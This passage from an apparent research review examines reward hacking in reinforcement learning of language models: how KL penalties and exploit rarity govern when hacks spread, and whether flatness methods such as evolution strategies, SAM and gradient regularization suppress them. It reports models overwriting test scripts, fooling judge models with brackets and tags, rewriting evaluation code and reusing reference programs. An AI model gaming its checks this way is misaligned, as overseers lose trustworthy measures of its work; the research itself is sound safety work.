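For example, suppose a useless output has a starting probability of 10⁻¹² but a reward of 1,000, while ordinary outputs receive about 1. A policy that produces the useless output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before receives about 10 more on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.22, so the penalty is 0.011 when β is 0.05. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity, so a large enough reward easily outweighs it.

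Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be. A pass-or-fail test avoids the problem of heavy-tailed errors because the reward cannot exceed 1. With this limit and β at 0.05, an exploit rarer than about 2 in a billion stays below break-even on every task.

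### What determines when hacking begins

The growth formula predicts that rarer exploits take over later. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, which wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run secretly rewarded one word.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
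| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only four times as long. That falls between the predictions of the natural-gradient formula (a little over twice as long) and the ordinary-gradient formula (about 25 times as long). Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, but the rarest word it tested already appeared in about one story in 600. With 128 samples per step, a one-in-a-million exploit would first appear after about 7,800 steps on average, and these runs lasted only 100.

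How soon the exploit appears also depends on what else the model can learn. In other runs, the model was given visible writing rules while a hidden reward favored the word "silver". The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule and almost never could, and after 47 steps when it had one easy rule that it always satisfied. It took 77 steps when the model had seven rules it could gradually get better at following. When honest attempts all score the same, the hidden word alone determines which attempts are above average.

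Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, separated how often a model produces an exploit from how often the exploit works. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with another language model judging the answers. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns studied, so the team added the patterns to the fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

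Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread had the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance rate. Acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in six runs, and starting frequency alone did so in two. Onset time was almost exactly inversely proportional to the product, as the ordinary-gradient formula predicts. All the hacking occurred on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones because fewer other answers in its group were accepted.

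Four further runs included a common exploit and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The common exploit always spread first. In three of the runs, the rarer one later replaced it. In the fourth, the model had already stopped producing the rarer exploit, so training could not reinforce it, and the common one remained.

Starting frequency is a less reliable guide across different training setups. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach a 50% rate. Onset came earlier when the policy made more attempts per problem, which made a rare hack more likely to appear, and its timing also varied between repeated runs of the same setup. These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within the same run.

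An exploit can also spread because it often appears in good answers, so a model learns part of it as a side effect of learning the task. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each rewarded feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Features more common in good answers than in bad ones led to hacking as early as step 68, while self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took until step 460 or later. Two features that were rare on their datasets never spread.

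Examples of cheating in earlier training directly raise the starting probability of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three, hacking rose most slowly when 5% of the examples were hacks. The examples may also have determined which exploit a model learned. A model trained on o4-mini's hacks almost always overwrote the checking code, while one trained without them changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Both methods earned full reward, so a difference in reward can't explain the choice.

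More capable models can find more difficult exploits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that such hacks should become more common once models pass the necessary capability threshold. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) supports the underlying idea by varying how hard an exploit is to find. Models learned to use a direct hint in the prompt within a few training steps, but took progressively longer when the hint required one, two or three steps of reasoning. But model size alone is a poor predictor of hacking. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after seeing examples, while Qwen models of similar size hacked on most problems.

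A model can also explore within a single long session. Roth and colleagues let three models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover a planted hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. These sessions involved no training, but if reinforcement learning used similar ones, a model that discovered a hack once could be rewarded for it many times.

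### Do policy gradients produce agents that seek reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that trained agents will not generally come to value reward itself. An agent rewarded for picking up trash learns to recognize and collect trash, without necessarily representing reward. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner adds that the hacking seen in practice differs from optimizing for reward. A model that hardcodes test answers has found an unintended solution, but it need not be searching for whatever would maximize its reward.

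Critics reply that gradient descent does select for policies that earn more reward. A policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than one that merely tries to complete the task, so training should favor it over time. One critic added that the agent may not need to discover anything unusual, because even on ordinary tasks, the behavior that earns the most reward can differ from completing the task. Turner answered that this explains why such a policy should win but does not describe the steps by which training would produce it.

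Turner's counterexample is an agent that has learned to value raspberries and could enter a maze to get a blueberry that gives 100 times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its values, it can avoid the maze, and if it does, training never reinforces seeking the blueberry. A critic objected that an agent able to predict the effects of training could also predict the blueberry's reward and would normally seek it. Another critic noted that a simple policy-gradient method can train a network that itself learns to plan for reward.

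The two sides disagree mainly about the trained agent's goals. The growth formula doesn't assume any particular goals, since an exploit spreads once the agent samples it and it earns more than average. But the agent's goals affect how often it tries a new exploit. An agent that has only learned particular habits may try an unfamiliar loophole once in a million attempts. Rarity would offer little protection against an agent that reasons about what the checker will accept, because it could try the loophole the first time it notices the opportunity.

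## Training methods that give up reward for flatness

Several methods train for flatness directly, rather than relying on the side effects of training noise, by maximizing return minus a penalty for sharpness. This is the trade-off described earlier, except that the developer chooses the weight μ. The methods measure sharpness differently, so their penalties can outweigh return gaps of different sizes.

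### Averaging return over random parameter changes

Evolution strategies train a model without calculating gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step makes 30 copies of the model and adds random noise to every parameter of each copy. The method then scores the copies and moves the model toward the noise patterns of those that scored above average:

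change in θ = α · average of (Z · ε)

Here ε is a copy's noise pattern before scaling by σ, the size of the change to each parameter. Z is the copy's score, in standard deviations above the mean, and α sets the step length.

Training therefore maximizes the average return of the noisy copies, which is lower than the return of the model itself if the maximum is sharp. In a direction with curvature c, a shift of length x lowers the return by ½cx², and x² averages σ². Adding up all the directions gives

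average return of the copies ≈ R(θ*) − ½σ² · (total curvature)

where the total curvature is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. An exploit wins only if its return gap is larger than ½σ² times its extra curvature. With σ = 0.001 and a curvature difference of 100,000, it must earn 0.05 more than the intended solution. Spread over 7 billion parameters, that difference is only about 0.000014 per parameter. To outweigh the coding agent's gap of 0.18, the difference would have to be 360,000, or 160,000 with σ = 0.0015.

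This weight does not shrink as data accumulate, unlike the weight on complexity in Bayesian learning. The scale of the rewards does not matter, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both the gap and the curvatures by 10. But the rescaling objection still applies, so training can reduce an exploit's penalty by finding a flatter parameter setting that produces the same exploit.

The formula also assumes bowl-shaped maxima, but a return between 0 and 1 cannot fall below 0. Once the noise breaks an exploit in nearly every copy, extra sharpness can barely lower the average return further.

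### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues tested for reward hacking by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". With GRPO and little or no KL penalty, the model sometimes learned to answer in short strings of meaningless symbols. The table gives averages over four runs per setting.

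| Method | Mean reward | KL divergence from the original model | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

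Evolution strategies avoided the hack without any KL penalty and earned about as much reward as GRPO. This is not evidence that flatness outweighed a higher reward, because the hack at best ties with a perfect short answer. Three meaningless symbols receive exactly the same reward as "Red". The reward averages also exclude the models that hacked, so they do not show how much reward those models received.

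Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the averaging described above, in which noisy copies of a hacked solution score badly because the solutions around it are usually poor. The second is that GRPO has many chances to find a hack because it samples each piece of text at random. Under evolution strategies, by contrast, each copy always gives its most probable answer, so a hack earns reward only if the noise makes it the most probable answer for some copy. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Qiu and colleagues say that their broader hypothesis, that the noise smooths out a jagged reward landscape, still needs direct evidence.

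Later work casts some doubt on the idea that evolution strategies find a different kind of solution. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn and got similar accuracy from both methods. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far. Most of this movement was a random walk along directions that hardly affect the task, and its squared length should grow as

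α² · d · T / N

for d parameters, T steps and N copies. With their settings, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, almost exactly what they measured. Yet accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two methods' solutions. On these tasks, then, evolution strategies had not found a separate, wider basin.

Evolution strategies did not always keep KL divergence low either. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its KL divergence on chemistry questions was 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. Over the four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models lose earlier abilities, while *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*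 (2026) finds that they largely keep them under suitable settings and attributes the earlier losses to overfitting. Both papers concern forgetting, and the result on reward hacking has not been replicated.

### Guarding against the worst nearby change

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) judges a solution by its result after the worst parameter change of length ρ or less, instead of its average result over random changes. In a bowl-shaped minimum, the worst change points in the direction of largest curvature, so the penalty is ½ρ² times that curvature. With ρ = 0.01, an exploit whose largest curvature is 1,000 higher needs 0.05 more reward for SAM to prefer it.

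Finding the true worst change would be too slow, so SAM approximates it. It calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the return fastest, and calculates the gradient again there. It then goes back to the original parameters and updates them with the second gradient.

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) added SAM to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained with ordinary PPO took the shortest route, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the agent trained with PPO and SAM kept a safer distance. A longer route usually earns less when nothing goes wrong, so the second agent seems to have given up some return for robustness.

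In their main experiments, on simulated walking and running robots, SAM did not give up reward for flatness. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAM cut the largest curvature from about 15,200 to 276 and raised the return from 4,758 to 6,523. When random noise disturbed the robot's actions, the return fell to 1,469 with PPO but only to 4,949 with SAM. The flatter solution had the higher return even without noise, so a preference for flatness did not have to overcome a lower return.

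Lee and Yoon also trained the robots on rewards with random noise added. After this training, HalfCheetah's return fell by 540 with SAM and by 1,132 without it. SAM reduced the harm from random errors in the reward, but an exploit is a systematic error that raises the reward every time it works.

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, combined SAM with evolution strategies. Their method uses one set of noisy copies to move the model toward lower reward, uses a second set to find an update from that point, and applies the update to the original parameters. They argue that plain evolution strategies tend toward sharp minima, which is the opposite of Qiu and colleagues' explanation. By the formula above, the averaging penalizes sharpness, but at a typical σ the penalty may be too small to matter.

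Across seven models, the combined method averaged 78.27% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.97% for plain evolution strategies and 78.34% for GRPO. It also reached the same training reward in fewer steps than plain evolution strategies, so flatness again did not reduce reward. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy rather than reward hacking.

### A penalty that vanishes at the optimum

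Gradient regularization penalizes the length of the gradient g. In terms of regret, training minimizes

regret + (γ/2) · |g|²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is often described as a preference for flat solutions, but the gradient is zero at every exact optimum, sharp or flat. If the coding agent's intended solution has a regret of 0.15 and its exploit a regret of 0, the penalty leaves both numbers unchanged. It cannot re-rank finished optima, as averaging over noisy copies can.

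The penalty can still affect where training goes in three ways. First, it can block the path to the exploit. With γ = 0.01, it adds 0.5 to the objective where the slope is 10, more than three times the 0.15 in regret that the exploit would save. If the slope steepens abruptly at the edge of the exploit's basin, with a curvature below −1/γ, the penalty creates a barrier there.

Noise also matters because it keeps the parameters away from the exact bottom. In a bowl with curvature a, the gradient at a distance x is ax, so the average penalty is (γ/2) · a² times the average of x². For the same amount of movement, a bowl with 100 times the curvature has 10,000 times the penalty. Since training estimates the gradient from a batch, the penalty also increases with sampling noise, which can be lower around an exploit that works almost every time.

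The third effect is on stability. In the same bowl, each step of gradient descent now gives

x(next) = (1 − η(a + γa²)) · x

so training is stable only if a + γa² is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the largest stable curvature is 200 without the penalty and 100 with γ = 0.01. A penalty that is zero at the optimum can therefore tighten a constraint on which optima training can settle in. The exact limit applies to plain gradient descent, and optimizers such as Adam change it.

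### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues give a reason to expect flat solutions to be more honest. Their argument has three steps:

1. Gradient regularization leads training to flat maxima of the proxy return.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs, each such pair reveals an error in the proxy. Fewer pairs therefore mean fewer errors of this kind.

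The second step builds on a result of Lee and Yoon. Suppose a policy picks an action by adding random noise to an average action, which depends on the policy's parameters. A small change in the parameters then shifts the average action. If such changes barely lower the return, these shifts must barely lower it too. Ackermann and colleagues use this to bound how steeply the proxy reward can change near the average action. Two similar actions can then receive very different rewards only if noise has moved at least one of them far from the average.

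For the third step, they measure the proxy's accuracy by how well it predicts which of two outputs people prefer. Let P be the probability that two sampled outputs lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. If the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, the proxy's excess prediction loss is at least

2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. For example, if K is 2, Lδ is 0.5 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

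Many sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate. But this is only a lower limit on the error, so a proxy can be inaccurate without having any. For example, a proxy that gave every output the same score would be useless but would have no sharp pairs.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. The proof covers continuous actions, but text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that in reasoning tasks, arguably only one answer deserves any reward. For the coding agent, changing one character can break a working repair, so the true reward is sharp too.

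Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, test the link between sharp rewards and inaccurate ones more directly, in image generation. They define sharpness as how far the reward falls under the worst small change to an image. This measure does not involve the network's parameters, so the rescaling objection does not apply. As they trained an image generator on one reward model, sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from two other models of human preference. Sharpness and the scores could both have drifted as training went on, so the correlations do not establish that sharpness causes bad images.

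Kim and Sim's method trains on the reward of a slightly worsened image, produced by slightly worsened parameters. Combined with one existing training method, it raised the training reward from 24.93 to 32.02 and one of the other scores from 0.03 to 0.53. In a study of 17 people, participants preferred the new images between 57% and 68% of the time, though Kim and Sim note that the study was too small to be conclusive. The training reward rose along with the other scores, so this is another case in which flatness did not reduce return.

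### Results of gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues apply gradient regularization to language models by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and calculating it again. They use the difference between the two gradients to determine how to change the parameters to shorten the gradient. In one experiment, this raised the time for each parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but it added little to the training time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

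They tested the method on GSM8K and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, a reward model scored the answers during training, and they measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. On GSM8K, the reward came from either fixed rules or a small language model acting as a judge, and they measured the share of test problems that the trained model solved.

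| Task and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rules, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rules, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

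The last row shows the most severe hacking. The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after training without regularization. The judge had access to the correct answers, but models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In the 0.5B runs, the gradient norm increased just as hacking began.

A model trained with gradient regularization and a 1.5B judge did as well as one trained without the regularization and with a 4B judge. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization had the largest advantage over the KL penalty when the reward model was inaccurate.

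In their comparisons with the KL penalty, Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on AlpacaFarm but only one on GSM8K, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap on GSM8K. They also stopped each AlpacaFarm run early, when its win rate was highest, so those results do not show what longer training would have done.

### Did the regularized models accept less reward?

Flatness outweighs reward only if a regularized model ends up with less proxy reward than it could have earned. On GSM8K with a rule-based reward, the 0.5B model trained with gradient regularization earned slightly less for formatting but solved more problems. Correct formatting was worth up to 3 points and a correct answer up to 2, so the accuracy gain of about 4 percentage points was worth about 0.08 points on average. That may have offset the lost formatting reward, so the result shows a shift from one part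 of the reward to another but not necessarily a lower total.

The runs with a judge are better evidence. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With gradient regularization, the scores rose less and accuracy kept improving. The regularized model therefore ended with a lower proxy return than the exploit would have given it. But the gradient penalty is zero once training converges to an optimum, so the model may not have reached the exploit before training stopped.

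Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which lengthen training under a KL penalty. About every 200 steps, the current policy becomes the new reference for the penalty, and a new round of training begins. Training for k rounds at penalty strength β has the same optimum as one round at β/k, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Five rounds at 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as one at 0.06, which lowers the break-even reward gap for a one-in-a-million exploit from about 4.1 to 0.83. If only this optimum mattered, resets would be equivalent to weakening the penalty.

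In practice, the resets did more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. Toward the end of training, runs with resets had about the same proxy reward as runs with the equivalent weaker penalty, but a much higher true reward. For Pythia 1B, resets raised the win rate against human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed strength of the ordinary penalty matched that. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

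Within each round, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's prediction loss all fell after the reward had leveled off. Flatness therefore seems to have acted much like a tie-breaker here, improving the true reward among policies with similar proxy rewards. It did not have to outweigh a large difference in return.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularization and SAM against an exploit that gave much more reward. They trained a 3B model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Without regularization, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, while the true reward, measured with the loophole removed, never rose much above 0.5.

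| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flatness method | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both methods delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. This is expected of gradient regularization if it acts mainly on the path training takes. SAM can change how finished optima rank, but the return gap here was about 0.4, and with ρ = 0.01, it would take a difference of 8,000 in the largest curvature to outweigh that. The runs also had a KL penalty, but with β = 0.001, it would offset a return gap of only about 0.014 for a one-in-a-million exploit.

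This preliminary workshop paper proposes a rival method, and stronger versions of the two penalties might have prevented hacking for longer. The rival method first trains the model briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which its weights move, and then allows only updates along those directions. True reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The method constrains the direction of learning and does not depend on the exploit being sharp, but it requires clean examples. Its protection may not last either, since the two less restrictive versions prevented hacking for only about 200 steps.

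The penalties in this section also work against an exploit only if it is sharper than the intended solution. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has flat but incorrect maxima, gradient regularization could cause reward hacking, and monitoring the length of the gradient could give false reassurance. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima. In the formula for evolution strategies, the penalty would then favor the exploit. With σ = 0.001, the method could prefer an exploit with 100,000 less total curvature than the intended solution even if the exploit received almost 0.05 less reward.

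## Exploits that are simpler or flatter than the intended behavior

Most arguments for using flatness against reward hacking assume that the exploit is the sharper solution. If it is the flatter one, the same preference helps it. Return and flatness can combine in four ways:

| | Exploit is sharper | Exploit is flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit earns more | Return favors the exploit, flatness favors the intended solution | Both favor the exploit |
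| Returns are equal | Flatness favors the intended solution | Flatness favors the exploit |

Return and flatness favor different solutions only when the exploit earns more but is sharper. The outcome then depends on how much more the exploit earns and on whether flatness acts as a tie-breaker, a trade-off or a constraint. If the exploit earns more and is also flatter, none of the three leads to the intended solution. Even a constraint fails, because any sharpness limit strict enough to exclude the exploit also excludes the sharper intended solution.

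In the earlier trade-off example, the sharper exploit had to earn more than 0.10 extra to win. An exploit that was flatter by the same amount would win even if it earned up to 0.10 less. The flat but incorrect maxima that Ackermann and colleagues warn about belong in the right-hand column.

### Why an exploit might be sharp

Designers usually notice when a reward mis-scores ordinary behavior, so the errors that remain may be narrow, meaning that an agent has to hit them precisely to exploit them. Ackermann and colleagues give the example of a language model judge that gives a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting. If the formatting changes slightly, the score may drop sharply. Kim and Sim connect this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an input causes a network to make a mistake.

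The post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* makes a similar argument about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. If this requires five exact actions, an agent that gets only four right probably gets little reward, because an incomplete plan to seize the reward button is useless for the real task.

Honest solutions can also be fragile. Suppose an exploit takes 5 steps, a repair takes 200, and every step has to be right. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the exploit works in 99.5% of attempts and the repair in 82%. If a change in the parameters lowers the success rate per step to 99%, the exploit still works in 95% of attempts, but the repair works in only 13%. Real repairs are less fragile than this because many different programs can pass the same tests and the agent can correct its mistakes, but a pass-or-fail test still gives no credit for a repair that is almost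 right.

These arguments are also about behavior, but flatness is a property of a network's parameters. According to the post, a network transforms parameters into behavior in a very complicated way, so a policy could lose reward abruptly when its behavior changes even if it is not at a sharp point in parameter space. The author expected the connection between behavior and parameters to be strongest in the last layer, which determines the probability of each action.

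### Sharpness in agents that repeat one word

An experiment tested this on agents made from the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each agent continued the phrase "Of the existential philosophers," and a sentiment classifier scored the result, usually between −0.5 and 0.5. Any text containing "Nietzsche" earned 1.0 instead, twice the usual maximum for honest text.

After ordinary training, 85% of the texts contained the word. The author's training method, which discourages the most probable next word when its estimated advantage is unusually large, reduced this to 26%. The two groups of 50 agents scored about the same on sentiment after the bonus was removed.

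For the sharpness test, the author added 1.0 to the reward for every "Nietzsche", with no upper limit, and examined ten ordinarily trained agents with this reward and with one that had no bonus. The test moved each network's weights along the direction of greatest curvature and recorded the training objective. For small shifts, the curvature was similar whether or not the agents were hacking. Larger shifts showed that the hacking agents were on higher peaks of the objective than the others. When only the last layer's weights moved, the objective barely fell for the non-hacking agents but fell steeply on one side for the hacking agents.

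This is evidence for sharp exploits, but most of the difference appeared away from the maximum. A penalty on curvature at the maximum might therefore have had little effect on which solution training reached, unless it applied mainly to the last layer.

The comparison also used two different rewards, so the exploit and the intended solution were not on the same landscape. The size of the bonus may explain part of the contrast. An agent that writes the word 20 times earns about 20, so halving its reward removes about 10, while halving an honest agent's reward removes at most 0.25. The author plotted an objective calculated from advantages instead of raw rewards, and cautions that its values are not comparable between runs. A single steep direction is also weak evidence of a basin's volume.

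The author calls the results "merely suggestive" of how the method would work in practice. One commenter objected that a single bonus word suits an algorithm that discourages one word at a time, and asked for a test in which a separate reward model stands in for the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues used such a setup in their summarization experiments, where sharpness and the reward model's errors fell together. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in return under 32 random changes to the parameters, but they compared one policy with itself at different times.

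In experiments with a loophole in mathematics prompts, Deng and colleagues found that the main directions in which the weights moved changed much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. This describes the path of training but doesn't show whether the exploit at its end is sharp. None of these three experiments directly compared the sharpness of an honest policy and an exploit. That would involve adding equally strong noise to the parameters of both, with the same task and proxy reward, and measuring how much return each loses.

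### One trick for every task

An exploit that works on every task can be simpler than solving each task. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference program that its kernel should have replaced, by copying it, wrapping it in error-handling code or inheriting its methods. The trick is much the same whatever the kernel computes, while an honest solution has to implement the particular operation.

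For the coding agent, suppose that each of 100 kinds of fault requires skills that add 5 to the learning coefficient, and that overwriting the test script adds 20. Then the total added is 500 for an agent that repairs everything and 20 for one that always cheats. This difference grows with the variety of the tasks. The total for the conditional exploiter is 520, because it keeps all the repair skills and also learns to overwrite the script.

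A simple exploit is not always the easiest behavior to learn. If a pretrained model could already repair 97 of the 100 kinds of fault, learning the other three would add only 15 units, less than the 20 for learning to cheat. But the learning coefficient counts every parameter a behavior depends on, including those set in pretraining, so constant cheating would still have the lower coefficient even if honest repair were quicker to finish learning.

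The kernel experiments cannot show whether models hack because the hack is simpler or because it earns more reward. *Kevin*'s explanation for the hacking is that when a model writes no correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only ones with positive reward, so normalizing the advantages reinforces them disproportionately. Switching to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model helped, but that model found a subtler shortcut. On tasks that required combining several operations in one kernel, it combined only the simple ones and left the computationally intensive ones, such as convolutions, to the existing library. Its developers then gave zero reward to any response that used the library's functional operators.

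A general exploit can also be hard to carry out. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models on coding tasks in which they could rewrite the code that evaluated them. The first rewrites failed because they included test cases that the models' own programs could not pass. When reward for honest solutions remained scarce, both models returned to hacking with different strategies and succeeded. The first version of the exploit depended on solving the task, so it was not much simpler than the intended behavior.

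Wu and Tang also used pairs of examples from general domains to look for directions inside the models that represent concepts. The direction for shortcuts tracked the hacking more closely than the directions for deception or for awareness of being evaluated. If a pretrained model already represents the general idea of a shortcut, it may need to learn little else to use a new exploit. Çağatan and Zhao likewise found that leading language models, without any training on text versions of the safety gridworlds, earned high visible reward in them while doing worse on the hidden objectives.

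Learned exploits can carry over to new tasks. The model that Khalifa and colleagues taught to cheat at arithmetic also cheated at programming, though less often on the harder problems. We would expect this if the model had learned something more general than how to pass one particular check, but the result does not measure the size of the exploit's basin.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to agents that train in many different environments. The best policy might recognize each environment and use a strategy made for it. But acquiring resources or control is useful in many environments, so a policy that always does this could be simpler than one with a separate strategy for each. Bayesian learning could then favor the general policy even if it earned less reward. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

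### Simple does not always mean flat

Simplicity and flatness usually go together in these arguments, because a behavior that depends on fewer parameters leaves more free to vary. But if a single parameter controls the whole exploit, a small change to it could remove the reward on every task at once.

Ackermann and colleagues used a reward for writing answers in the required format. Gradient regularization slightly reduced this behavior while improving the answers. This is a useful test because the behavior is simple and earns reward on every problem, so a preference for flatness might be expected to encourage it.

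A similar pattern appeared when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems from the MATH dataset, rewarding correct answers. Without gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With it, both rose, to 16.2% and 89.2%. The differences are small, and gradient regularization does not measure flatness directly, but it did not favor the easiest source of reward in either case.

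Greater capability may make complicated exploits flatter. A commenter on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* suggested that a more capable agent could recover from its mistakes while cheating. The post's author questioned this, arguing that intelligence does not change where the reward departs from the true objective, though it could change which policies training reaches. The commenter replied with an analogy to landing on an aircraft carrier. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react will crash after a late mistake, so ejecting over the sea is safer. A pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct mistakes, so landing becomes the robust plan. The commenter also argued that even if 99% of reward-hacking policies were sharp, an agent that searched more policies would be more likely to find one that wasn't.

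Being able to retry can make an exploit much flatter. Suppose that noise in the parameters lowers the chance of successfully overwriting a test script from 98% to 70%. An agent with one attempt loses 0.28 of expected return. An agent that can check the result and try up to three times still succeeds about 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent, so it loses less than 0.03. Honest repairs can also become more robust when the agent can run the tests and fix its mistakes.

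### Long answers and lists

Reward model biases are a more common example of an error that need not be narrow. Elliott and colleagues mention a preference for lists and the preference for longer answers described earlier.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 for every word. Two answers that differ by 10 words differ by only 0.02 in reward, which would not count as a sharp pair in the theory of Ackermann and colleagues. Yet a 500-word answer earns 0.8 more than a 100-word answer of the same quality. The error grows gradually with length, so a policy can exploit it without depending on a precise output.

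When a reward favors lists, the score jumps as soon as an answer is formatted as one. A policy that almost always writes lists can still be far from the point where that jump occurs. A small change in its parameters may alter the wording or the number of items, but the answer will still be a list and still earn the bonus.

Some weaknesses of reward models involve more than one simple cue. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test with 1,203 pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and one that exploits the reward model, covering 13 patterns of hacking. All eight reward models tested failed severely on particular patterns. *HARVE* also proposes a repair that identifies several internal directions associated with hacking and removes their influence from the final layer, which calculates the score. Its analysis suggests that a structure with several dimensions captures hacking better than isolated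 surface features do. A policy that exploits just one of these weaknesses could still be simple.

### A level path from sailing to shuttling

In the Boat Race game, sailing laps and shuttling across one arrow tile earn the same proxy reward, so the geometry of the landscape could affect which behavior a policy learns. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* explores the landscape around policies that sail laps. Among the directions in parameter space that barely change an estimate of the proxy return, its method chooses those that make the policy's actions most different from the original ones. It moves the parameters along these directions, then makes small corrections to restore the estimate.

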